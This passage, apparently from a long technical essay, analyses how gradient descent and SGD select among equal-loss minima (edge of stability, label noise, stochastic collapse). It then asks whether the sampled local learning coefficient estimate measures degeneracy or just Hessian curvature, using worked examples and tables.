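Which stable minimum a run reaches depends on where it starts. Write r for the error ab − 1. One step changes a by −2ηbr and b by −2ηar. When we square the new weights and subtract, the terms of first order in η cancel, and the imbalance a² − b² is multiplied by

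1 − 4η²r².

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives this identity for half the loss, where a step twice as large has the same effect. For very small steps the factor is practically 1, so the initial imbalance determines the final position, regardless of how sharp the minimum is there. Larger steps reduce the imbalance, but only while the error is nonzero.

This explains what happens when a run starts near an unstable minimum but doesn't diverge. The minima near (3.5, 0.3) have a curvature of about 25, above the limit of 20 for η = 0.1. A run starting there has an error that flips sign at every step and grows from 0.05 to about 2 over 11 steps. These large errors cut the imbalance from 12.2 to 6.6, and the run settles near (2.59, 0.39), where the curvature is about 14. With a tiny step size, it would have ended near (3.5, 0.29).

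The run therefore overshoots the limit, ending with curvature below it. Hofmann shows that when the initial curvature is slightly above the limit, the final curvature is about as far below it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) reports the same overshoot in two related factorization problems. Both runs started with weights of 5 and 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and curvature above the limit, and ended with curvature clearly below it.

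*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) proves that when gradient descent factors a number into two vectors, large steps bring the vectors closer in size. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (2023) argues that this balancing depends on the regularity of the loss function as well as the step size.

The same limit can stop a run that is moving towards higher curvature. In the minimal example of *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), the valley floor slopes slightly downward towards where the walls are steeper. Gradient descent follows the slope until the curvature reaches 2/η, about 6.7 for the example's step size of 0.3, then settles there after some fluctuations. Cohen and colleagues had already observed this pattern in real networks and named it the edge of stability. A network that ends at a curvature near 2/η may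 therefore have been moving towards sharper minima until the step size stopped it.

### When the choice changes the predictions

All points on the curve ab = 1 compute the same function, so the choice among them cannot affect predictions on new data. Hofmann studies a variant where the choice can affect predictions, using a single tanh unit with incoming weight w, outgoing weight v and loss ½(v tanh(w) − 1)². The minima again form a smooth valley, v = 1/tanh(w), with λ = 1/2 everywhere. The curvature is very high near w = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.83 at w ≈ 1.22, and rises towards 1 as w grows and the unit saturates.

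For step sizes between 2 and about 2.41, only minima in a window around the flattest point are stable. This loss is equivalent to that of fitting v tanh(wx) to one example, x = 1 with the answer 1. The minima with positive w all fit this example equally well and have the same λ, but their predictions differ at other inputs, ranging from 0.5 to 1 at x = 0.5. With a step size of 2.2, only those with w between about 0.96 and 1.80 are stable, so the step size narrows the range of predictions at x = 0.5 to between 0.60 and 0.76.

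Wu and colleagues show a similar effect in a network with 1,000 ReLU units trained on 30 noisy points. Across step sizes from 0.01 to 0.5, larger steps produced functions with fewer linear pieces. This agrees with the curvature account, but it is not evidence against the degeneracy account, because a function with fewer pieces may also leave more parameters free, lowering λ. Wu and colleagues add that very flat minima can also overfit.

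### Noise in the labels

Noise can move the parameters along the valley even when every minimum in reach is stable. Suppose each step of training on (ab − 1)² uses a target of 1 + ξ, where ξ is a fresh random error with standard deviation σ. The identity for the imbalance still holds, with r − ξ in place of r. On the curve ab = 1, r is zero but ξ is not, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. Each error changes the smaller weight more than the larger one, so over many steps the two become closer in size.

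Hofmann calculates the rate near the balanced point, which is about 0.0005 per step for η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, so the imbalance halves roughly every 1,400 steps. Although the minima have equal loss and equal λ, the algorithm brings the weights close to (1, 1) with no prior and no weight decay, while the posterior with a flat prior stays uniform in log(a/b).

Earlier theory had linked noise to low curvature. Hofmann credits Blanc et al. and Damian et al. with showing that gradient descent with noisy labels drifts towards flat minima. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, solved a model of a straight valley whose curvature h varies along its floor, with noise variance κ times as large across the valley as along it. In the long run, the probability of finding the parameters at a given place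 along the floor is proportional to h^(−κ/2).

If the noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions), then κ = 1 and the probability is proportional to the width of the valley, which gives the same 1/√h factor as in the posterior. A place with 50 times the curvature is about 7 times less likely. With κ = 10, it is about 300 million times less likely. Much of the preference for flatness in this model therefore comes from the direction of the noise and has no counterpart in the posterior. Yang and colleagues added this noise by hand and gave it the same strength everywhere along the valley floor.

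A second model generated the noise by shifting the loss at random, and the lowest point of its valley was not the flattest. Weak noise left the parameters at the lowest point. Stronger noise moved them to flatter points with higher loss, and very strong noise made training diverge.

### When noise favours sharper minima

Label noise does not always favour flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, analysed linear networks with several layers and several outputs. They start from an earlier result that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with small steps approximately minimises

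L + (η/4) × the average squared length of the minibatch gradient.

At a global minimum the average gradient is zero, so the second term measures only how much the gradient fluctuates from batch to batch. Among minima of equal loss, SGD should therefore end up at the one where the gradient fluctuates least. On the curve ab = 1 with label noise, the mean squared gradient from one example is 4σ²(a² + b²), which is proportional to the curvature, so both are smallest at (1, 1).

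Adding a second output separates the two. Let the network output abx and acx, with correct answers x and 0. The minima are the points with ab = 1 and c = 0, the Hessian rank is 2 and λ = 1 at all of them. Suppose the labels for the two outputs have noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The trace of the Hessian is 2(2a² + b²), but the mean squared gradient is

4[σ₁²b² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)a²].

Noise on the second output reaches the weights through a. If that noise is strong, a small a reduces the fluctuations but requires a large b. Setting b = 1/a and minimising the fluctuations gives a⁴ = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

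| σ₂/σ₁ | a | b | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.17 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 200 |

Minimising the fluctuations gives the lowest possible trace, 5.7, only when the noise is equal. Xu and colleagues prove the general version for deep linear networks, showing that SGD selects the flattest global minimum if and only if the label noise is isotropic across the outputs. Otherwise the selected minimum can be arbitrarily sharp. In their model the selected sharpness does not depend on the starting point, so sharpness rises during training from a flat start and falls from a sharp one. The direction of change in a single run therefore does not show what SGD prefers.

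They also trained small multilayer, recurrent and transformer networks on regression and classification, and the final sharpness grew as the label noise became less equal. In the linear network, the growth stopped when they switched to full-batch gradient descent, as the theory predicts. They conjecture that language models may sharpen for the same reason, since some words are much easier to predict than others.

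The theory assumes that noise remains at the minimum. If the network fits every label exactly, each example's gradient is zero there, so the noise vanishes. On ab = 1 with clean labels, SGD stops wherever it first reaches a stable part of the curve. The theory also assumes small steps. The solution in the last row of the table has a largest eigenvalue of about 200, so a run with η = 0.1 could not settle there, regardless of the noise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover the edge of stability and that large steps may suppress the sharpening.

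SGD thus favors flatter minima when the labels keep some noise that the network cannot fit, that noise is equally strong in every output, and the steps are small. Large steps add an upper limit on sharpness, with or without noise. λ does not enter the rule in any of these cases, but all the minima compared here have the same λ, so the examples cannot show what SGD does when λ differs.

### Collapse onto smaller networks

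Noise can also pull SGD towards places where a hidden unit has only zero weights or duplicates another unit, which are typical sources of degeneracy. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that SGD cannot leave such places. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, the unit's gradients are zero on every batch. If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical.

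Whether SGD is drawn to such a set depends on the noise near it. In the ab network, suppose the correct output is s·x, with s > 0, and start with a = b = t, close to zero. One step multiplies t by about 1 + 2η(s + ξ). Whether t grows or shrinks over many steps depends on the average logarithm of this factor, which is about 2ηs − 2η²σ² for small steps. The signal makes t grow, while the noise makes it shrink because a gain and a loss of the same percentage leave a net loss. If s < ησ², the weights collapse to zero and the network never learns the signal.

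With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, this happens to every s below 0.1. SGD then settles at the origin, which for any non-zero s is a saddle with a higher loss than the minima. Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove a condition of the same form for a single neuron with a smooth activation function. They also give a one-parameter example in which strong noise traps the process at a local maximum of the loss.

The posterior similarly favors simple solutions when data are scarce, but with a Gaussian prior, its density stops peaking at the origin once n is large enough. SGD with fresh label noise stays at the origin however long it runs, because its threshold for leaving depends on the step size and the noise, not on n.

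Collapse does not always separate degeneracy from flatness either. When s = 0, the loss is a²b², and any amount of label noise draws the weights to the crossing of the two axes. Degeneracy and flatness both favour this point, because it has the highest m and zero curvature.

Duplicated units are a more informative case. Suppose two tanh units must reproduce the output A tanh(bx) of one unit, with A and b non-zero. If both have incoming weight b, their outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ only need to add up to A. Expanding the loss as in the earlier tanh example gives two squared terms and one fourth-order term, so λ = 5/4 for every such split. If instead the second unit has outgoing weight zero and an unrelated incoming weight, λ = 3/2. The degeneracy rule therefore favours duplicated incoming weights. The rank rule does too, because the rank is 2 with duplicated weights and 3 in the other case.

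But collapse onto identical units also requires a₁ = a₂, and λ is the same whether or not the split is equal. The trace of the Hessian depends on the split through a₁² + a₂² and is lowest when the two weights are equal. Degeneracy can explain the duplication, but explaining the final step to identical units requires curvature or the noise itself.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using GELU units. After training, many layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent units. When the researchers kept the step size large for longer before reducing it, the networks had fewer independent units and higher final test accuracy, even though accuracy had stopped improving before the reduction.

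These results support the claim that collapse occurs in real networks, but they don't confirm every detail of the theory. The theory's noise strength depends on the step size divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should act like larger steps, but changing the batch size in the experiments shifted the number of independent units in complicated ways. The theorem for many dimensions also gives only a sufficient condition, and only for a continuous-time approximation of SGD. The experiments count units instead of estimating λ, so they show a preference for smaller subnetworks but don't measure how degenerate the solutions are.

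### Diffusion governed by the learning coefficient

*Almost Bayesian* makes a more direct case that λ governs SGD. In its picture of late training as diffusion through a porous space, the pores are the regions of low loss and λ acts as their fractal dimension. The distance travelled in time t grows as t^(1/d_w), with

d_w = 2λ/d_s.

The spectral dimension d_s describes how fast the particle reaches new states. The exponent d_w is 2 in ordinary Brownian motion, and a higher value means slower spreading. The speed of diffusion on a length scale ξ is D = ξ^(2 − d_w). If D is roughly constant in a region, the long-run density there is proportional to exp(−L_n/D), up to a constant in the exponent. This density is a tempered posterior, which is a posterior with a flat prior and the log-likelihood multiplied by a constant.

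Label noise drives the weights along the curve ab = 1 to (1, 1), and with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot reach (10, 0.1). These preferences arise even though λ and the loss are constant along the curve. If d_s is constant too, the formula does not capture them, because it gives the same density at every minimum. The long-run distribution it predicts along the curve is uniform in log(a/b), like the flat-prior posterior.

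The formula fails here because it replaces the noise matrix with a single number, which treats the noise as equally strong in all directions. On the curve, label noise pushes the weights only across the valley, never along it. *Almost Bayesian* justifies the replacement by assuming that the noise matrix is proportional to the Hessian and showing that its distance from a multiple of the identity matrix goes to zero for small steps or large batches. But the noise matrix itself goes to zero at the same rate, so the error does not shrink relative to the matrix. For the two eigenvalues on the curve, the error of the best single number is 71 per cent of the matrix's size, whatever the step size and batch size.

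The paper's experiments cover small language models, image classifiers and many networks trained on handwritten digits. In most of them, displacement closely followed a power law. To find d_s, the paper fits the slope of log displacement against log time and multiplies it by 2λ̂. A good fit therefore shows that displacement follows a power law, but not that λ determines the exponent. The paper also confirms a predicted inequality, d_s ≤ λ. With d_s calculated this way, the inequality is equivalent to the slope being at most 1/2, meaning that the weights spread no faster than in Brownian motion. It would also hold with any positive number in place of λ̂.

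The paper's comparison of SGD with an approximate posterior is more relevant. The paper trained many identical networks on a small two-class problem, grouped the solutions into clusters, and sampled the posterior with a separate method. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction with λ̂, the two distributions almost agreed. The correction has one free parameter, the scale ξ, which the paper chose by comparing the theoretical distribution with the observed one. At the chosen value of 0.5, with d_s held fixed, the formula makes diffusion faster where λ is higher, which is the opposite of what the paper describes.

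The account also holds only if SGD reaches a steady state without persistent probability currents, which label noise may prevent, according to the paper. Yang and colleagues found such currents in their valley model, where anisotropic noise kept the probability circulating around the final solution. In the two-class problem, SGD's solutions did concentrate at low λ̂, as the diffusion account predicts. But a preference for flat minima would produce the same pattern if λ̂ tends to be lower where the curvature is lower.

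## Whether measured degeneracy is flatness under another name

If λ̂ tends to be lower where the curvature is lower, we can't tell from a low λ̂ in a trained network whether training prefers degeneracy or low curvature. This problem may affect claims about the degeneracy of large networks in general, because they rest on λ̂, which might only measure the Hessian indirectly. To find out, we need to know how the estimator works and what it returns when the loss has only curvature.

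### From free energy to an average loss

Lau and colleagues start from the leading terms of the free energy, F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) from F and dividing by log n would give λ, but F is the logarithm of an integral over a neighbourhood of w*, which is infeasible to compute in a large network. Watanabe found a way to replace F with an average that requires only samples.

The trick is to weaken the data. Replace the factor exp(−nL_n(w)) in the posterior with exp(−nβL_n(w)), where the number β, called the inverse temperature, is below 1. The n examples then count as only nβ examples, and minus the logarithm of the mass near w* is roughly

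nβL_n(w*) + λ log(nβ).

Now differentiate with respect to β. The derivative of the exact quantity is the average of nL_n over the weakened posterior. The derivative of the approximation is nL_n(w*) + λ/β. Setting the two equal gives

λ ≈ nβ × (average sampled loss − L_n(w*)).

Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n because the average of nL_n at that value equals nL_n(w*) + λ log n, which matches the leading terms of F. With 50,000 examples, β is about 0.092, so the data have the weight of about 4,600 examples.

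The samples also have to stay near w*. Lau and colleagues add a restoring force of strength γ, which makes the sampling density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). The procedure is then:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a small random batch, and change the weights by (ε/2) × [−nβg − γ(w − w*)], where ε is now the step size.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every weight.
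4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times, and discard the samples from before the loss levelled off.
5. Average the loss over the remaining samples and report λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − L_n(w*)).

The moves in the middle of the list are steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a standard sampling method, and each takes about as much compute as a training step. The restoring force replaces the hard-edged ball that the theory covers. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that sampling with this force recovers λ, under conditions on γ that nobody has worked out.

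The procedure also assumes that w* is a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate when w* is on a slope. If the loss near w* is exactly linear with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. This is negative, although λ never can be, and its size depends on the slope and γ even though the Hessian is zero.

### Tests against exact values

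Deep linear networks are the most realistic networks for which λ is known. Lau and colleagues generated up to 100 random ones at each of six sizes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million. They used γ = 1, between 100,000 and a million examples, and sampling runs of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, keeping only the last tenth of each run. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values over the whole range, even when the same data were used to train the weights and to estimate λ.

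Furman and Lau checked separately whether small batches distort the result. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full gradient and corrects its numerical errors. The two samplers' results agreed for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the "exact" λ in the test on linear networks was only a lower bound. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all of a network's perfect solutions, and a randomly generated solution can have a higher one. The paper instead computes λ at the solution where the sampler starts, for the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters and for arbitrary solutions in networks of up to about 10,000.

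Plain SGLD did less well on this test. Its estimates were accurate at arbitrary solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of the runs diverged. An average error of zero at some step size is also weak evidence of accuracy, because steps that are too small give underestimates and steps that are too large give overestimates, so the error has to cross zero at some point. Versions that scale each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these, RMSProp-SGLD, partly because it fails conspicuously when the step size is too large, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

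No theorem explains why any of these samplers work here. Existing guarantees hold only if the gradient grows slowly enough, and the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast when there are two or more layers.

### What the estimator returns on a quadratic loss

Suppose now that the loss is exactly L_n(w*) + ½ Σ h_i z_i², where z_i is the displacement along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian and h_i its curvature. Lau and colleagues do not work out this case, but the answer follows from their definition in a few lines. The sampling density is a Gaussian in which z_i has variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). The average excess loss is therefore ½ Σ h_i/(nβh_i + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

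λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

On a quadratic loss, λ̂ depends only on the Hessian eigenvalues h_i and the settings n, β and γ. A direction adds about ½ to λ̂ if nβh_i is far above γ, and almost nothing if it is far below. Dividing the numerator and denominator of each term by nβ turns the sum into Σ h_i/(h_i + δ), with δ = γ/(nβ). This is MacKay's effective number of parameters, also called the effective dimension, and λ̂ is half of it.

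*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) interprets that number as a count of the directions in parameter space that the data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) computes it from the Hessian of a trained network for the same purpose. Muta and Imaizumi note that it is at most the Hessian rank r. On a quadratic loss, λ̂ therefore cannot exceed r/2.

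Take a network with 1,000 parameters, ten curvatures of 1 and 990 curvatures of 0.0001. All the curvatures are positive, so the exact λ is 500. With n = 50,000, the formula gives:

| γ | From the 10 steep directions | From the 990 shallow directions | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 485 | 490 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 156 | 161 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 22 | 27 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7 |

When a sampler works poorly, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, and the estimate falls from 161 to 27 as γ increases across that range. They warn that a large γ can outweigh the effect of the loss's shape, as it does in the last row. With a very small γ, the samples are no longer local. Even at γ = 1, they lie at a typical distance of 26 from the trained weights, and few real losses would stay quadratic that far out. More data also improves the estimate λ̂, which reaches 450 with γ = 1 and about 1.3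 million examples.

A short sampling run limits how far the samples spread, much as a restoring force does. Along a nearly flat direction the samples spread as a random walk, so their variance after T steps is at most εT. In the tests on linear networks, εT was between 0.001 and 0.005, whereas a restoring force of 1 would let the variance grow to 1. In the shallow directions, a run that short has about the same effect as setting γ between 200 and 1,000. In the example, the estimate would be 5 or 6 instead of 161. The loss would still be rising slowly when the run ended, and Lau and colleagues warn that a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. Slow spreading may also explain why SGLD estimates are too low at the most degenerate solutions.

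Even on a quadratic loss, though, λ̂ differs from sharpness. In the example, the ten steep directions make up 99 per cent of the trace, while at γ = 1 the 990 shallow ones make up 97 per cent of λ̂. Doubling the ten large curvatures would double the sharpness but leave λ̂ almost unchanged. Raising γ moves the estimator from rank towards trace, but it comes close to the trace only when γ is far above nβ times the largest eigenvalue.

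### What is left after subtracting curvature

On any other loss, subtracting the quadratic formula's value from λ̂ shows what λ̂ measures beyond curvature. No one seems to have published this difference for a trained network.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Cai on the loss u²v², whose Hessian is zero where the two valleys cross. The quadratic formula therefore gives λ = 0 there, but the exact value is 1/2. With nβ = 10,000, a weak restoring force and a starting point slightly off the crossing, the standard estimator averaged 0.40 and a variant based on the variance of the loss averaged 0.43. Numerical integration shows that they should return 0.43 and 0.42 at these settings, and curvature at the crossing contributes nothing to these values.

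The result still depends on γ. For sampling centred on the crossing, Cai derives

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

when nβ/γ² is large. With 50,000 examples and γ = 1, this gives 0.41. With γ = 100 the approximation breaks down, and Cai's exact formula gives 0.14. The correction shrinks only logarithmically because the multiplicity m is 2 at the crossing. To bring λ̂ within 0.01 of 1/2 at γ = 1, nβ would have to exceed 10⁴².

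The tests on deep linear networks are better evidence that λ̂ contains more than curvature, although Hitchcock and Hoogland do not use them for this. At their most degenerate solutions, the products of consecutive matrices have the lowest rank that the target allows. Call that rank q, and let all N matrices be d×d. To first order, changing the weights can then alter the product of all the matrices in only q(2d − q) independent ways, so this is the Hessian rank. Aoyagi's formula gives

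λ = q(2d − q)/2 + (d − q)²(N + 1)/(4N)

if N divides d − q. The first term is half the rank. The second comes entirely from higher-order terms in the loss.

For ten matrices of width 1,000 (ten million entries in total) and a target of rank 100, the two terms are 95,000 and 222,750. An estimator that responded only to curvature at the solution would be at least 70 per cent too low. RMSProp-SGLD had small average errors over a range of step sizes in networks of about this size. In those networks, half the Hessian rank falls below λ by an amount that depends on the ranks of the targets, but the shortfall would have been visible unless the targets had nearly full rank.

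Something similar should be possible in a non-linear network without knowing λ. One could run the sampler twice with the same settings, once on the network's loss and once on its quadratic approximation at w*. Errors from short runs and large steps would affect both results, and the difference would show what λ̂ measures beyond the quadratic approximation. In a small network one could also compute every eigenvalue, as Zhang and colleagues did for their 1,320 parameters, and use the formula.

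### The scale of the measurement

The difference can also be negative. For example, the loss hy² + y⁴ with a small positive h has second derivative 2h at its minimum, so λ is exactly 1/2. The two terms are equal at y² = h, where each is h², and the fourth-order term dominates at higher losses. A posterior with n examples concentrates on losses up to about 1/n. The apparent exponent is therefore about 1/4 when n is well below 1/h² and about 1/2 when n is well above it.

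For h = 0.01 and a negligible restoring force, integrating over the weakened posterior gives these estimates:

| n | nβ | λ̂ | Quadratic formula | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 117,000 | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 17 million | 1 million | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The crossover comes somewhat later than 1/h² = 10,000 because the estimator uses n/log n in place of n. Here curvature gives the exact λ at every n, while λ̂ approaches it only with millions of examples. Until then λ̂ is a poor estimate of λ, but it can be more useful than the exact value because it describes the shape of the loss further out, which determines how much posterior mass the region has at that n.

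Bushnaq and colleagues build this dependence into the definition. They drop the limit and define a learning coefficient at tolerance ε,

λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the slope of log V against log ε. Their example, c²w² + w⁴, is the same loss with h = c². (They put the crossover at ε ≈ c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.) They propose 2λ(ε) as the effective number of parameters of a network, with ε set to the level of differences in behaviour that one is willing to ignore. For this purpose they measure how far the network's outputs move, not how far its loss rises, so that two different functions with the same average loss do not count as equivalent. They call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest, for instance, the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

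A description that depends on scale, such as λ̂, is also less fragile than λ. If h is exactly zero, λ is 1/4. If a tiny change in the data makes h one billionth, λ jumps to 1/2, but detecting the change would take at least about 10¹⁸ examples. Because λ̂ changes smoothly with h, it still applies when a curvature is only close to zero. This matters because real data are unlikely to make a curvature exactly zero unless a symmetry or a dead unit forces it to be.

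However, λ̂ loses some of the guarantees that hold for λ. Smooth invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, but Lau and colleagues stress that the proof needs the limit ε → 0. It fails for V(ε) at any fixed ε. Suppose that rescaling the weights raises one curvature from 0.0001 to 0.005 without changing the function, as moving along the curve ab = 1 can do. With n = 50,000 and γ = 1, the quadratic formula then gives a contribution of 0.48 from that direction, up from 0.16. Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness therefore also applies to λ̂, but less strongly and only for directions near the threshold. Furman and Lau found that rescaling a ReLU network did not change λ̂, but only with suitable preconditioning, which adjusts the sampler's step in each direction.

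### The relabelling argument

The case that low λ̂ is flatness under another name rests on three premises:

- Flatness and λ both describe the volume of near-optimal parameters around a solution.
- Where λ is easy to work out, on the floor of a smooth valley, it is half the Hessian rank, so it adds nothing to the Hessian.
- The estimator perturbs the weights and records how much the loss rises, and established measures of flatness do the same.

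Lau and colleagues largely accept the premise about volume, describing λ as a version of basin broadness that takes singularities into account. Unlike the flatness literature, they consider the exponent in V(ε) more significant than the constant, which curvature sets. At the size of real datasets, the constant can still determine which solution is preferred, as it did with the wide bowl and the steep trough. If "flat" means a large volume at a given tolerance, low λ̂ and flatness are closely related, and the remaining dispute is about the Hessian.

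The premise about smooth valleys is true, but the conclusion does not follow. Lau and colleagues concede that a suitably corrected Laplace formula works for what they call a very benign type of degeneracy. They say that Smith and Le, and Zhang and colleagues, take only "a small step up the degeneracy ladder". The crossings in linear networks and the tanh network with matching Hessians show that less benign cases occur in ordinary architectures, not only in invented losses, though these examples do not show that training ends at such points.

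The third premise refers to measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of predictors with randomly perturbed weights. These measures usually add Gaussian noise of the same variance σ² to every weight. The average rise in loss is then about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that λ̂ can be viewed as a measure of this kind with a special choice of noise. They argue that Gaussian noise is the wrong choice because the posterior around a singular minimum is not Gaussian.

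This defence is narrower than it needs to be, because measured degeneracy differs from sharpness even without singularities. When the posterior is exactly Gaussian, the sampler still spreads less in steep directions than in shallow ones, and that alone turns the trace into a count of directions. However, this count is MacKay's, which is a function of the Hessian, so the reply does not answer a critic who is willing to call such a count flatness. Only a gap between λ̂ and the quadratic formula would answer that critic. Linear networks provide such a gap, but nobody seems to have measured one in a trained non-linear network.

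Lau and colleagues also defend λ on theoretical grounds. In Bayesian learning, λ provably determines the free energy to leading order, while the case for basin broadness rests on attempts to find an empirical connection with model complexity. They expect λ to be useful outside the Bayesian setting too, but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalisation carries over. The theory is a reason to care about λ, but it does not establish that the sampler's estimate of λ differs from curvature.

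A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* offers a more conciliatory defence. It calls the broad-basin intuition "broadly correct" but in need of heavy caveats, because low-dimensional pictures of basins mislead and because λ also responds to crossing valleys. It adds that λ not only removes redundant parameters from the count but also reflects how slowly the loss rises in the degenerate directions. The examples in this section and earlier ones support these points, but they don't support the comment's further claim that λ dominates from about 200 data points onward. At n = 200 and γ = 1, Cai's formula gives 0.33 for u²v² instead of 0.5, and the network with 990 shallow directions gives a λ̂ of about 7 instead of 500.

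### How much data the limit needs

The most serious objection to reading λ̂ as a property of a singularity concerns wide non-linear networks, where reaching the limit can require more data than any possible dataset contains. A simple example is a network with one input x, many tanh units and a target of zero. Its output is Σ a_i tanh(b_i x), and the estimator starts with all the weights at zero, where the network fits perfectly. The Hessian there is zero, so the quadratic formula applied to the whole network gives 0.

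However, when the incoming weights b_i are fixed, the loss is exactly quadratic in the outgoing weights a_i. Applying the quadratic formula to the a_i alone and averaging over the sampled b_i therefore gives λ̂ exactly. Each combination of outgoing weights contributes at most ½, and only if its curvature is above γ/(nβ), so λ̂ is at most about half the number of curvatures above this threshold.

Very few terms in the expansion of tanh(bx) noticeably affect the loss when x has a standard Gaussian distribution, the incoming weights stay between −1 and 1, and the restoring force on the outgoing weights keeps the output of order one. The expansion uses Hermite polynomials, the standard basis for functions of a Gaussian input, and contains only odd degrees. At b = 1, the squared size of the degree-k term falls off roughly as e^(−π√k), and it falls faster for smaller b. Terms whose squared size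 is much smaller than 1/n have no noticeable effect on the loss, so the highest degree that matters grows only as (log n/π)². Half the degrees up to that one are odd, and each contributes at most ½, which limits λ̂ to roughly (log n)²/(4π²).

The exact λ grows with the width, from 5 for 100 units, where the last required term has degree 19, to 50 for 10,000 units, where that term has degree 199.

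| Hidden units | Exact λ | Upper limit on λ̂ at a million examples | Examples before the last required term matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | about 5 | about 2 million |
| 10,000 | 50 | about 5 | more than 10²⁰ |

The objection is weak for the narrow network, since the relevant terms become visible with a large but realistic dataset. For the wide network, λ̂ at a million examples is at most about a tenth of λ, and adding units would raise λ but not this upper bound. At this sample size, the wide network's effective complexity under the posterior is far lower than its singularity implies, so a free energy calculated from the exact λ would overstate the penalty for this solution by hundreds of units.

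The calibration on deep linear networks could not have revealed this problem. A linear unit has only a degree-1 term, so a linear network lacks the long series of ever weaker terms that matter only with more data. The sampler's accuracy in those networks shows that it can measure higher-order degeneracy, but not that it reaches the limit in a network with tanh units.

The result is also a problem for the relabelling argument. In the wide tanh network, λ̂ is far from λ, but it is not a function of the Hessian at the solution either, because that Hessian is zero while λ̂ is positive. λ̂ measures how many directions the data can resolve in a finite region around the solution, which the second derivatives at a single point do not determine.

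## What trained networks show

An observation in a trained network can distinguish between the degeneracy and curvature accounts only if they predicted different outcomes for it. Many published observations don't meet this condition because λ̂ and sharpness usually rise and fall together.

If λ̂ and the trace move in different directions, sharpness cannot stand in for λ̂. But MacKay's count of curved directions still might, unless λ̂ also differs from half that count, which is the value the quadratic formula gives.

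### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They varied one setting of SGD at a time, such as momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. They used five random seeds per value and estimated λ̂ throughout training.

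| Setting | Values | Held fixed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (step size) | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. The training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it could not explain the differences in accuracy.

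The degeneracy account predicts the link between λ and accuracy, at least for Bayesian learning. Watanabe proved that when some parameter reproduces the true distribution, averaging predictions over the posterior gives an expected excess loss of about λ/n. However, the posterior has no learning rate, so the theory does not predict how λ should depend on the learning rate.

The curvature account predicts flatter minima at higher learning rates, because the stability limit 2/η falls from 400 at the lowest learning rate to 10 at the highest, which excludes sharper minima. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, summarise earlier reports that larger learning rates favour flatter minima. They also cite several studies in which lowering the learning rate during pretraining let language models enter sharper regions. Keskar and colleagues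 linked large batches to sharp minima in 2017. λ̂ would therefore be lower at high learning rates and small batches even if it simply followed sharpness, so these results do not separate the two accounts.

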